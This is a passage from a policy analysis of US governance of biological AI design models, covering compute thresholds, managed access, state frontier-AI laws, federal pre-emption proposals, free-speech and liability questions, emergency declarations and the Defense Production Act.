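| Threshold in the three state laws | 10²⁶ | $200 million |

A developer could therefore train about 50 models like Evo 2 for the price of one that reaches the states' threshold. Specialising a finished model costs far less. King and colleagues further trained theirs on about 15,000 phage genomes. If these were about as long as ΦX174's, they contained some 80 million letters in total, and one training pass through them would cost tens of dollars even with the largest version of Evo 2.

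The 2023 threshold came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which set a general threshold of 10²⁶ and a lower one for biological models. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The states copied the general threshold, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes for Illinois, but not the biological one.

Lowering the number alone would not bring these models under the state laws. The Illinois law, like California's, covers only models trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks, which arguably leaves out a model that works only with genomes. The main duties also fall only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, while Evo 2 came from a non-profit institute. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) partly acknowledges the problem, stating that models from smaller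 companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

A low threshold for biological models, by contrast, would include many harmless ones. The number of operations measures how much training a model had, but is a poor guide to whether it learned about crop enzymes or influenza. A regulator could still use a low threshold to decide which developers must answer a few questions, and reserve testing and restrictions for models with a capability on Pannu's list.

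### Controlling who can use a model

A developer can also keep a powerful model on its own computers and sell or lend access to it, usually through an application programming interface (API) to which customers send requests. The developer can then check who the customers are, watch for suspicious patterns and cut someone off, none of which it can do once a customer has the weights.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative published a framework for such managed access in January 2026. As Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe it, the framework sorts biological AI tools into four risk levels and sets out how to verify the user, their institution and the project at each level. The requirements also depend on whether the user gets the full model or only API access.

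Some developers already do something similar. In May 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model, and limited it to vetted biodefence organisations, the US government and allied governments. Google DeepMind at first offered AlphaFold 3, its protein-structure model, only through a web server for non-commercial research. After researchers complained, it released the code and made the weights available on request to eligible academics. The AlphaFold 3 case suggests that voluntary limits are hard to maintain when a developer's most important users object to them.

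Checking users also costs money that university laboratories rarely have for this purpose. The Belfer Center report proposes that the federal government run a secure platform where developers could host their models, with shared identity checks and monitoring. It also proposes binding national standards for who may use which tools, and suggests modelling the penalties on financial sanctions law, under which a company can owe a civil fine even if it did not mean to deal with a forbidden customer.

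As with DNA orders, an identity check can't show what someone intends to do. Edward You, a former FBI agent who helped write the 2010 federal guidance on DNA orders, recalls in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that the effort produced good ways to recognise dangerous sequences but did much less to understand customers' behaviour. Managed access could repeat that mistake, since several of the scientists in Anthropic's September 2026 cases might have passed a check that required only an institution and a plausible project. Monitoring what users do after approval would therefore matter as much as approving them.

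### State laws on frontier developers

No US federal law requires developers to manage the biological risks of their models. The binding duties come from California, New York and Illinois, whose laws share what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "the same core regulatory template".

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
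| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with over $500 million in annual revenue | The same | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
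| Names biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The source for New York's deadline and revenue test is The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). All three states require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains that developers in California must describe how they set risk thresholds, reduce risks and protect model weights, and publish a report before releasing a covered model.

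The three states' laws include biological harm in their definition of catastrophic risk, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes as consistent across the states. The definition covers the risk that a model will give expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon, contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. While Illinois was considering its bill, WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reported that three leading companies had found in their own evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon.

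But the definition refers to weapons, so it would probably not cover the harm if a well-meaning laboratory followed a model's advice and accidentally released a pathogen. GovAI considers such accidents a neglected danger.

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as engrossed in the Illinois General Assembly before the governor signed it, has a narrow reporting duty. Developers must report a biological incident only when a catastrophic risk has caused harm, or when someone is hurt or killed because a model's weights were stolen or tampered with. They need not file an incident report if they discover that a model can design a dangerous virus, or if they catch a user trying to make one. None of Anthropic's five cases would have triggered a report. The Belfer Center report proposes a federal system that would cover dangerous capabilities, malicious use and failed safeguards before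 anyone is hurt.

Illinois goes further than the other two states on verification. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the state's law, signed on 6 July 2026, as the first to mandate independent safety audits. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer and must see unredacted documents. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The auditor checks only whether the company complied with the law and its own framework. Because the state has set no biological threshold, a company that set a lax one and kept to it could pass.

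### Anthropic's proposal and federal pre-emption

Congress could override these state laws, and President Trump has urged it to do so. In March 2026 the White House proposed a single national standard that would displace many state rules. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues found no safeguards for biological risks in the proposal. An earlier attempt failed in 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on new state AI laws from a budget bill.

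Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic opposed overriding state laws without a strong federal replacement. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes such a replacement. It would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for four kinds of catastrophic risk, including biological weapons.

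Anthropic's proposal would require more outside scrutiny than the state laws. Developers would publish a risk report every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of the report's reasoning, including any disagreement about the level of risk. The Illinois auditor, by contrast, mainly checks compliance. Developers would report serious incidents within 15 days, including the theft of model weights even if nobody was hurt. The proposal also offers lawmakers several ways to let an agency or a court block unsafe models.

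Anthropic's framework deserves some suspicion because it comes from a company it would regulate, but it would place real burdens on Anthropic. Its scope is too narrow for biology. By the estimates above, Evo 2 took about a fifth of the proposed number of operations, and its developer would probably fall below the financial threshold as well. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. There is a good case for adopting one now for specialised biological models.

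OpenAI published a rival proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal spelled out how state law would be overridden far more fully than it spelled out thresholds, measurement methods or the institutions that would do the assessing. If Congress enacted the proposal in that form, the state duties could disappear before the federal ones were working.

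### Free speech

Any American law that restricts models or data will face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects scientific publication and some software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute about encryption programs, a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

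A government defending a rule on biological models would rely on the second case. It would argue that nobody reads billions of weights to learn an idea, and that people want them mainly for what they do. Opponents would reply that researchers publish models to share their methods and let others check their results. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that legal scholars also disagree about a model's outputs. A rule would be easier to defend if a court treated it as regulating the design and sale of a commercial product, with only incidental effects on speech.

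Requiring permission before publication is the approach most vulnerable to legal challenge, because courts are especially hostile to restraints imposed in advance. Nuclear weapons are a partial exception. Federal law treats certain information about their design as secret from the moment it exists, and biology has no equivalent. Courts have rarely tested even the nuclear rule. In 1979 the government obtained an order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

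The data levels may be harder to defend legally than a duty to test a model, because they would stop a privately funded scientist from freely publishing her own measurements, and facts are closer to traditional speech than a working program is. Specific definitions would help, as would fixed deadlines and independent appeals, which Bloomfield and colleagues include for fairness as well as speed. Conditions on federal grants would be legally safer but would not reach the private laboratories that the proposal is meant to include.

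### Harm to open science

Modern biology depends heavily on shared data. AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of hundreds of millions of proteins, was trained on about 150,000 known structures that scientists had deposited in a public database. Restricting similar databases could slow vaccine and drug development, and would burden scientists working on dangerous viruses the most.

Supporters reply that the great majority of biological data would stay at level 0. Medical researchers already accept limits on patients' genetic records and still do useful work with them. But Bloomfield and colleagues note that NIH committees can take months to decide on requests for genetic data, and that scientists have found some decisions arbitrary and hard to appeal. An understaffed Pathogen Data Board could have the same problems. Small laboratories would also need secure computers powerful enough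 to train AI models, so the proposal asks Congress to fund them.

Data controls could also make open models safer to publish. If the data needed to retrain a model for harm were hard to get, its developer would have less reason to withhold the weights. This might help scientists who mostly need models, but those who mostly produce virus data would have more paperwork.

### Models anyone can download

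Rules adopted now come too late for the open-weight models already in circulation, including Evo 2. Developers abroad could also release new models that American law does not cover.

This objection is strong against relying on access controls alone, but weaker against regulating future releases. If later models are much more capable than today's, the last chance to control them will be before they are first released. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want federal standards for these releases, including a documented assessment of potential misuse before a developer publishes the weights of an advanced biological design tool. The assessment should include an attempt to retrain the model on the data its developer left out, since the experiment with Evo 2 showed how much such retraining can change a model.

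Controls on functional data may stay effective longer than controls on models, because producing the data takes laboratory work, money and expertise, while copying a model only requires downloading it. But data can also leak, and a foreign laboratory might publish the same measurements.

### Liability as an alternative

Some critics of advance regulation would prefer to have courts hold developers liable for the harm they cause. Developers know their models better than an agency does, so the threat of a lawsuit could encourage precautions that no regulator had thought of. A victim can already sue under ordinary state law, but must show that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the harm. Causation would be difficult to prove after a biological attack, because investigators might never learn which model the attacker used, and the developer would argue that the attacker's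 crime caused the harm.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe two ways a new law could make such cases easier. One is to define reasonable care, as California's SB 1047 tried to do before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan, test for catastrophic misuse and be able to shut a model down. Under the Belfer Center report's interpretation, a developer that skipped these steps would have had to prove that it had not been careless.

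The stricter approach is to hold developers liable for harm even if they took every precaution. Supporters compare AI models to wild animals, whose owners must pay for any damage the animals do, however carefully they were kept. The comparison fits a general-purpose model that behaves unpredictably better than it fits a biological design tool, where the main danger is that the tool will do exactly what a malicious user asks.

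Liability works poorly for the worst biological risks. A pandemic could cause far more damage than any company could pay for, so the threat of a lawsuit would not reflect the full cost. The university laboratories and non-profit institutes that release many biological models could pay even less. The Belfer Center report therefore treats lawsuits as a backstop to safety rules that apply before release.

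Proposals still differ on whether following those rules should protect a developer in court. The White House's March 2026 proposal would stop states from penalising developers when someone else uses their models to break the law. The Belfer Center report proposes some legal protection for companies that comply in good faith, to reward investment in safety. Anthropic argues that compliance should bring no immunity, even though the company would benefit from it. Anthropic's position is the safer one while the biological tests are this immature, because a company could pass every required test and still release a dangerous model.

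## What would count as an emergency

Screening duties, model tests and liability would be standing rules, meaning legal duties that apply at all times, even before anyone has identified a particular danger. An emergency power becomes available, or becomes wider, only once an official finds or declares a specified danger. For example, a standing rule might require every developer to test a biological model before releasing it. An emergency power might let an official delay the release of one model for a month because of what the tests found.

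The constitutional scholar Edward Corwin described emergencies as conditions too unsettled or too rare for the law to handle by rule. This test is useful for AI and biology because some of the dangers are predictable. Developers keep releasing more capable models, any of which could turn out to have a dangerous ability, and a government that expects this problem to recur can write a rule for it.

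Anyone drafting an emergency power has to specify what triggers it, who decides that the trigger has occurred, and when the power ends. In early December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency. Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the President can declare a national emergency, so the senator's declaration had no legal effect.

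### The main US declarations

Three kinds of federal declaration matter most for biology.

| | Public health emergency | National emergency | Stafford Act emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A disease presents a public health emergency, or such an emergency "otherwise exists" | Whatever the President judges to be an emergency | States need federal help to save lives, protect health or property, or avert a catastrophe |
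| Who decides | The Secretary of HHS | The President | The President, usually at a governor's request |
| Main effect | Grants, contracts and investigations | Access to powers in other laws | Federal money, supplies and staff for states |
| When it ends | After 90 days, unless the Secretary renews it | After a year, unless the President renews it | No fixed date |

Section 319 of the Public Health Service Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, lets the Secretary declare a public health emergency after consulting public health officials. The Secretary may then "take such action as may be appropriate" and must notify Congress within 48 hours. The law's examples of such action are narrower than that wording suggests, covering ways to spend money and study the disease. Section 319 sets no penalty for a company that declines to help.

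The National Emergencies Act, which appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, does not define an emergency. Declaring one gives the President access to powers that Congress has placed in other laws. A guide by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, lists 136 of these powers. They include controlling industrial production and closing communications facilities, according to POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*.

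The Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, also allows the President to declare a "major disaster", which brings more aid than an emergency declaration. That category covers natural catastrophes, along with fires, floods and explosions from any cause. President Trump approved major-disaster declarations for every state during the COVID-19 pandemic, but it would be harder to call an engineered virus a natural catastrophe. The Act's definition of an emergency does not require a natural cause.

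### Acting before anyone is ill

All three declarations can come before the harm, though some more easily than others. Presidents often declare Stafford Act emergencies before a hurricane arrives. HHS declared a public health emergency for Florida under section 319 in September 2022, while Hurricane Ian was still offshore. But forecasters could see the hurricane and estimate when it would land. It would be much harder to argue that a public health emergency "exists" because an AI model might help someone make a virus.

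A national emergency is the easiest kind to declare early. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists one that President George H. W. Bush declared in 1990 over the spread of chemical and biological weapons. President Clinton replaced it in 1994 with a broader one that included nuclear weapons. The 1994 emergency rests on a continuing threat and did not require an outbreak. President Trump extended it in November 2025, in the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Proliferation of Weapons* (2025).

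Other health laws also provide for action before an emergency. The *Project BioShield Act* of 2004 let HHS authorise unapproved medicines for emergency use when officials find a significant potential for an emergency involving a heightened risk of biological attack. HHS may also draw on a Public Health Emergency Fund if it finds "significant potential" for an emergency, although Congress has rarely put money in the fund. A standing rule in another section of the U.S. Code requires HHS to review the national stockpile of medicines against current threats every year.

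American law therefore allows a response to a biological danger before anyone is ill, but at that stage it mostly provides money, medicines, and sanctions and export controls against foreigners. None of the three declarations clearly lets an official hold back an AI model or stop a shipment of DNA. The Defense Production Act, which can make companies give government orders priority, is a separate source of power.

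### Four situations

How much these declarations would help depends on how far a danger has developed. The table shows whether officials could plausibly make each one.

| Situation | Public health emergency | National emergency | Stafford Act emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test shows that a model has crossed a biological danger threshold | Very doubtful | Yes | Doubtful |
| A developer releases a dangerous biological model with open weights | Very doubtful | Yes | Doubtful |
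| Several suppliers receive suspicious DNA orders | Arguable, if the orders point to an attack | Yes | Arguable, if the orders point to an attack |
| Laboratories confirm an engineered outbreak | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a test showed that a new model had reached CB-2, the higher of Anthropic's two danger levels, the President could declare a national emergency but would then have to find a suitable power in another law. However, the developer usually runs the test and interprets the result, and no federal law requires it to tell the government. Officials can't use an emergency power against a danger they don't know about, so a standing duty to report such results would have to come first. Since developers already test each major model, a standing rule could also set the conditions for releasing one that crosses the threshold.

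If the developer has already released the model's weights, an order to take the files down might slow their spread but could not recall copies already downloaded. An emergency power that begins only at release is therefore too late to control the model, and preventing the release would require a review beforehand. Officials could still prepare for the model's misuse by telling suppliers which sequences to watch for, or by buying tests and treatments. The BioShield power might help if officials could name the agent an attacker was likely to make.

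The suspicious orders make a better case for an emergency power. Suppose three suppliers each received an order for part of the same dangerous virus, and the customers shared a delivery address. Investigators could seek warrants without declaring an emergency, because trying to make a biological agent for use as a weapon is already a federal crime. The government could also ask a court for an injunction against the suspects. But criminal law does not require every other supplier to hold matching orders while investigators find out who the customers are. An emergency power could require a short hold. If the customers turned out to be vaccine researchers, they would get their DNA a week or two late.

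The same power might need to cover cloud laboratories. In Goldsmith's interview *Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall on Bioweapons in the Age of AI*, Sherwood-Randall, who led the Belfer Center report, worries about AI agents that send orders to such laboratories with no human involved. She sees "no break point" between ordering the virus and making it. An emergency hold could create one if the laboratory knew which orders to stop.

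An engineered outbreak would justify all three declarations, but laboratories may need time to confirm that someone engineered the pathogen. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues note that officials often have to decide on treatments, military readiness and warnings to other countries before they know the source. But none of the three declarations depends on the disease's origin. The weakness is more practical than legal. The same report finds that the White House has eliminated its dedicated biosecurity expertise, and that it is unclear whether agencies still rehearse their protocol for biological incidents.

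### The argument for earlier triggers

The case for a new power that begins with evidence of what AI can do, before any outbreak, can be set out in four steps:

1. A biological attack or accident could do fast and irreversible harm.
2. Ordinary review takes months.
3. Existing emergency declarations look for an event.
4. Governments should therefore have a power that begins with warning signs.

Nobody can recall a contagious virus or downloaded model weights, so the claim about irreversible harm is sound but incomplete. Sceptics can answer that a model's abilities do not hurt anyone until somebody does the laboratory work, which most novices in the 2025 trial failed to complete. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, largely agrees, writing that AI has not yet removed the physical barriers.

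Laboratory work takes time, but that time helps only if someone notices what is happening, and a person using a downloaded model may give no sign until they order something. Irreversibility is therefore a strong reason to act before a developer releases weights or a supplier ships DNA. It is a weaker reason to act on a test score alone, because a developer with the only copy of a model can still switch it off.

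Review is slow. The new federal panel may take months over a proposal, and OSTP replaced the research policy long after its deadline. But standing rules don't have to be slow. A rule that bars a model's release until it passes a test takes effect without anyone having to act quickly.

Supporters of emergency powers can reply that a rule covers only the dangers its drafters foresaw. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a RAND report (Lee et al., 2026), finds that existing frameworks cannot respond to new hazardous capabilities in near real time. The AI-designed phages support this argument, because they quickly made part of the National Academies' assessment out of date. This justifies a reserve power for unforeseen dangers, but not the use of emergency powers for every new model.

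The 1994 weapons emergency and the Florida declaration show that the claim about existing declarations is only partly true. Supporters could correct it by saying that the declarations available early do not include the power to stop the dangerous step. Congress would then need to specify an action, such as a 14-day hold on a DNA shipment, and the facts that would justify it. Broadening the definition of "emergency" would add little, because the President can already declare a national emergency over almost anything.

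The conclusion is the hardest step to defend because warning signs are ambiguous. Officials who can act on them will sometimes be wrong, and a false alarm could delay a useful medical model or ruin a small supplier. Waiting for certainty is also risky. Goldsmith, a law professor, suggested to Sherwood-Randall that governments do not take such threats seriously enough until after they occur, and she did not dispute it.

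Panjabi argues that agreeing on a trigger in advance also protects against overreaction. In 2023, while he worked at the White House, he learned that H5N1 flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the President at once. Panjabi advised waiting, because his team had already agreed to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of an emergency. Officials compared data from nearby emergency rooms with earlier years and found no unexpected rise.

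The example is persuasive for influenza, which health agencies have tracked for decades. A similar trigger for AI would be harder to apply because there are no earlier years to compare with and experts disagree about how to interpret the tests. That makes it more important to agree in advance on what evidence would count as an emergency, and to begin with measures that officials can easily reverse.

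### Comparing if-then triggers

Several proposals try to define such triggers by pairing a particular development with a particular response. The National Academies recommended this approach in their 2025 report on AI and biology, and *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) reproduces the recommendation. The table shows some of its examples beside the three warning signs that Panjabi published in October 2026.

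| Proposal | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| National Academies | Researchers find clear links between viral sequences and virulence | Test whether AI models can predict or design virulence |
| National Academies | A model could predictably generate a new virus able to copy itself | Assess the risk that someone could develop a bioweapon |
| Panjabi | Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need expert judgement | Have independent evaluators test models before deployment |
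| Panjabi | A dangerous AI-generated sequence reaches a DNA supplier or an automated laboratory | Use watermarks and tracing tools for biological design systems |
| Panjabi | AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | Expand screening at DNA suppliers, cloud laboratories and benchtop machines |

The National Academies' triggers come earliest, because they start with the data a model could learn from. This gives officials time and interferes little with research. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* defends that restraint, arguing that restrictions based on speculation would slow work on vaccines and treatments. The drawback is that the Academies' examples lead only to more monitoring or assessment. For instance, some AI-designed phages can already copy themselves, but most of the designs King and colleagues built failed. Officials would have to decide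 whether that success rate counts as "predictably", and if it did, the prescribed response would be to assess the risk.

The RAND framework goes further by linking specific capabilities and risk thresholds for biological tools to policy responses, including steps that policymakers can take before a tool reaches a threshold. In *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, other RAND researchers report strong support for this approach among workshop participants, who wanted specific, measurable signs of risk instead of broad hypothetical scenarios. The framework still faces the same measurement problem as Pannu's plan.

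Panjabi's signs are closer to harm, and they concern what people manage to do, which is better evidence than a model's answers to dangerous questions. But most of the responses he proposes would be needed before the signs appeared. Independent testing is one of the main ways to detect the first sign, and a watermark helps only if the developer adds it before the design reaches a supplier. Read this way, his list is a better argument for standing rules than for emergency powers.

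His third sign could also appear too late. The strongest proof that AI reduces the need for laboratory experience would come from a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, but developers had released newer models by the time that trial's results came out. A trigger that requires such proof would nearly always concern an older generation of AI. Smaller tests would produce results sooner but give more false alarms, so they should lead only to mild responses, such as further testing or a short delay.

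Someone also has to decide whether a trigger has occurred. The National Academies assigned monitoring to the Department of Defense and the AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI. The White House Accord on Superintelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed in October 2026, instead calls for independent assessments and oversight by company boards. Panjabi objects that it largely leaves companies to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

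### Safeguards against abuse

In 1952, when the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the nation's steel mills, Justice Robert Jackson warned that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, argues that this has now happened. Excluding orders under the main sanctions law, President Trump issued about as many emergency orders in one year as any recent predecessor did in a whole presidency. One of them declared an energy emergency over insufficient supply while the administration was trying to block wind power.

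Trump used an emergency declaration to fund a border wall after Congress refused the money. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Goitein (2025) quotes him as saying at the time, "I didn't need to do this." A president with a vague power over AI could likewise use it to get around Congress or to pressure a company for unrelated reasons.

An expiry date is the simplest safeguard, but it does little if the official who declared the emergency can also renew it. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and President Trump renewed it for another year in the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026). A second Iran emergency remains in effect even though, according to the Brennan Center's list, it technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice was late. The 90-day limit in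 section 319 has the same weakness, since the Secretary can renew an emergency on the same facts.

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally gave Congress a stronger check, letting the two chambers end an emergency without the President's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha*. Congress must now pass a joint resolution, which the President can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. *National Emergencies Act* (Greene, 2025) reports that members had submitted 16 resolutions to end emergencies by February 2025, and only one had become law. President Biden signed that resolution in 2023, ending the COVID-19 emergency.

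One remedy is to make emergencies end unless Congress approves them. *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026) proposes short expiry periods, congressional approval and closer court review, according to EconoTimes' summary, *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). This would suit a biological emergency power well. Investigators could often resolve a set of suspicious orders before the first deadline, and a credible threat of a pandemic should win votes in Congress. A divided Congress might let a necessary measure lapse, which is a reason to allow enough time for a vote, but not unlimited renewals.

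Courts have been better at enforcing the limits of emergency powers than at deciding whether an emergency exists, because they often treat the declaration as a political question. The Supreme Court struck down Biden's cancellation of student loans and, in February 2026, Trump's global tariffs because the laws invoked did not authorise those actions. Diamond notes that nearly 100 emergency provisions require only a declaration, which leaves a judge little to check. He wants courts to take a "harder look" at doubtful emergencies by holding evidentiary hearings and allowing challengers to obtain more documents.

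Congress could make that review easier by specifying in the law which facts an emergency requires. A judge can check whether two suppliers received orders for parts of the same listed virus, but would struggle to decide whether AI poses an extraordinary threat to the nation. Some of the evidence would be secret or highly technical, so a court might need closed hearings and its own scientific advisers. A quick hearing would matter most to a small company, which might not survive a long hold even if it eventually won its case.

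Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose two further ways to limit officials' discretion. A fund for detecting outbreaks would release extra money automatically once measures of disease crossed preset thresholds. They also suggest that activating a reserve of private laboratory and manufacturing capacity might require a joint decision by the secretaries of defence and health. An automatic trigger is reasonable for funding because a false alarm mainly wastes money. An order that stops a company's work can do more damage, so it is safer to require two officials to agree on it and to publish their reasons as far as secrecy allows.

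## The Defense Production Act: making companies report, supply and cooperate

Emergency declarations give officials money and access to powers in other laws. In a biological crisis, officials would also need help from private companies, including test makers, laboratories and AI developers. The main American law for getting that help is the Defense Production Act, which the government can use without declaring an emergency.

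Congress passed the Act in September 1950, at the start of the Korean War. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Congress modeled it on two wartime laws that had given President Franklin Roosevelt sweeping control of the economy. Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that Congress let several of the Act's powers expire in 1953, including those to requisition property and to cap wages and prices. The government therefore can't use the Act to seize a laboratory or take ownership of an AI model.

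### Four ways to get help

Four of the remaining powers matter most for biology.

| Power | What officials can do | Can a company refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities and allocations (Title I) | Put a government order ahead of other customers' orders, or direct how materials, services and facilities are shared out | Only on limited grounds |
| Financial incentives (Title III) | Offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand production | Yes |
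| Industry surveys (section 705) | Demand information about a company's work and capacity | No |
| Voluntary agreements (section 708) | Let competitors plan together with some protection from antitrust law | Yes |

A priority order is an ordinary contract with a priority rating attached. Suppose HHS places one for ten million test kits. If the manufacturer can fill the order, it must accept it and deliver on time, even if that delays customers who ordered earlier. The manufacturer passes the rating on to its own suppliers, so a company that makes the swabs must also put this order first. The manufacturer can't charge more than it would for a comparable order. It may reject the order on certain grounds, for example if it doesn't supply the product.

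Section 707 of the Act protects a company from liability for complying with a government order, including when customers sue because their own orders arrive late as a result. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), a case about the herbicide Agent Orange, the Supreme Court held that this protection is only a defence and does not oblige the government to reimburse a company that pays to settle a lawsuit.

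Allocation goes further than putting one order ahead of others, because it lets officials decide who gets a scarce product. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used it to keep certain masks and gloves from leaving the country. The President may control how a material is distributed across the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without causing appreciable hardship.

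Title III works through financial incentives. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that Congress provided $10 billion in 2021 alone for use of the Act against COVID-19. Such incentives can get a factory built, but they work too slowly to supply tests in the first weeks of an outbreak.

Officials need to know what capacity exists before they can direct it, and the surveys help them find out. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security conducts the surveys and can ask about research, suppliers, customers, finances and business strategy. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues find that it has substantial latitude in choosing whom to ask. The questions must concern industry's ability to support national defence and must not duplicate information the government already has. HHS can also simply request information, as it did from makers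 of essential medicines in February 2024, but companies may ignore such a request.

### What counts as national defence, and who decides

The Act's definition of "national defense" extends well beyond the armed forces to homeland security, stockpiling, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. As with the emergency declarations, an outbreak can qualify whatever its origin.

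The Act gives most of these powers to the President, who has delegated many of them to department heads. Under a 2012 executive order, the Secretary of HHS is responsible for "health resources", which include drugs, medical devices, and the facilities and services needed to diagnose or treat disease. HHS's preparedness office, ASPR, runs the department's programme under the Act. The Department of Commerce handles most other industrial goods and services. An order for laboratory tests would clearly fall to HHS, while an order for computing time would more naturally go through Commerce, even if the time were needed to design vaccines.

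A person who wilfully disobeys a priority order or ignores a survey faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The government can also seek a court order. The fine is negligible for a large AI company, which would be more likely to comply because of a court order or the threat of prison for an executive.

### Whether the Act is in force

The Act is in force as of 6 December 2026, but most of it will expire after 11 December unless Congress extends it again. In August, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues and the Congressional Research Service both gave the expiry date as 30 September. Congress then changed the date in a stopgap funding bill (Congressional Record, 2026), which the President signed on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026).

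The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists four provisions of the Act that have no expiry date, including the sections on voluntary agreements and on liability. The powers to issue priority orders and to demand information would both lapse without reauthorization.

The Act lapsed in October and November 2025. According to *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, a note to clients from the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies could not issue new priority contracts or add a rating to an existing contract during the lapse. They could arguably still place new priority orders under certain contracts that already had a rating. If an outbreak began during a lapse, HHS might therefore get help faster from a company it already had a contract with than from one it had never dealt with. Congress would probably renew the Act quickly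 in a pandemic, but even a week's delay could matter.

H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the law for longer, until September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026. In June, its sponsors also tried to add its text to the annual defence bill through *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Davidson, 2026).

### The 2020 pandemic agreement

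Competing companies can break antitrust law by agreeing who will make what. In a pandemic, the government may want them to coordinate in this way, so that five manufacturers don't all make ventilators while nobody makes tubing.

In August 2020 FEMA used section 708 to create a committee of federal agencies and private companies for making and distributing scarce medical supplies. According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, the committee had a five-year mandate and twelve objectives. Subcommittees wrote a plan of action for each area of work, and companies chose whether to join it. A participant later accused of breaking antitrust law could defend itself by showing that it had acted within the plan and followed section 708's other rules.

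The protection is rightly narrow, since companies might otherwise use an emergency to fix prices. FEMA did not publish the agreement until five months after the President declared COVID-19 a national emergency, and the subcommittees still had to write their plans. A faster outbreak could do much of its damage in that time. Officials could write the next agreement now, because section 708 never expires and does not require an outbreak.

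Such an agreement might also help prevent attacks. If an AI developer bans a user for trying to design a virus, it has no routine way to warn the companies that might sell that user DNA. A voluntary agreement could reduce the antitrust risk of sharing warnings among competitors, but it would not override a company's privacy promises to its customers. Congress also wrote the section with production and supply in mind, so the government would have to argue that preventing an attack counts as preparedness.

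The government has few forums for these discussions with industry. In March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dissolved a council where agencies and companies could talk confidentially. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also find no standing mechanism for sharing intelligence about biological threats with the companies building frontier models. They want the government to designate biotechnology as critical infrastructure, which would give the sector its own formal coordinating body.

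### The 2023 reporting duty

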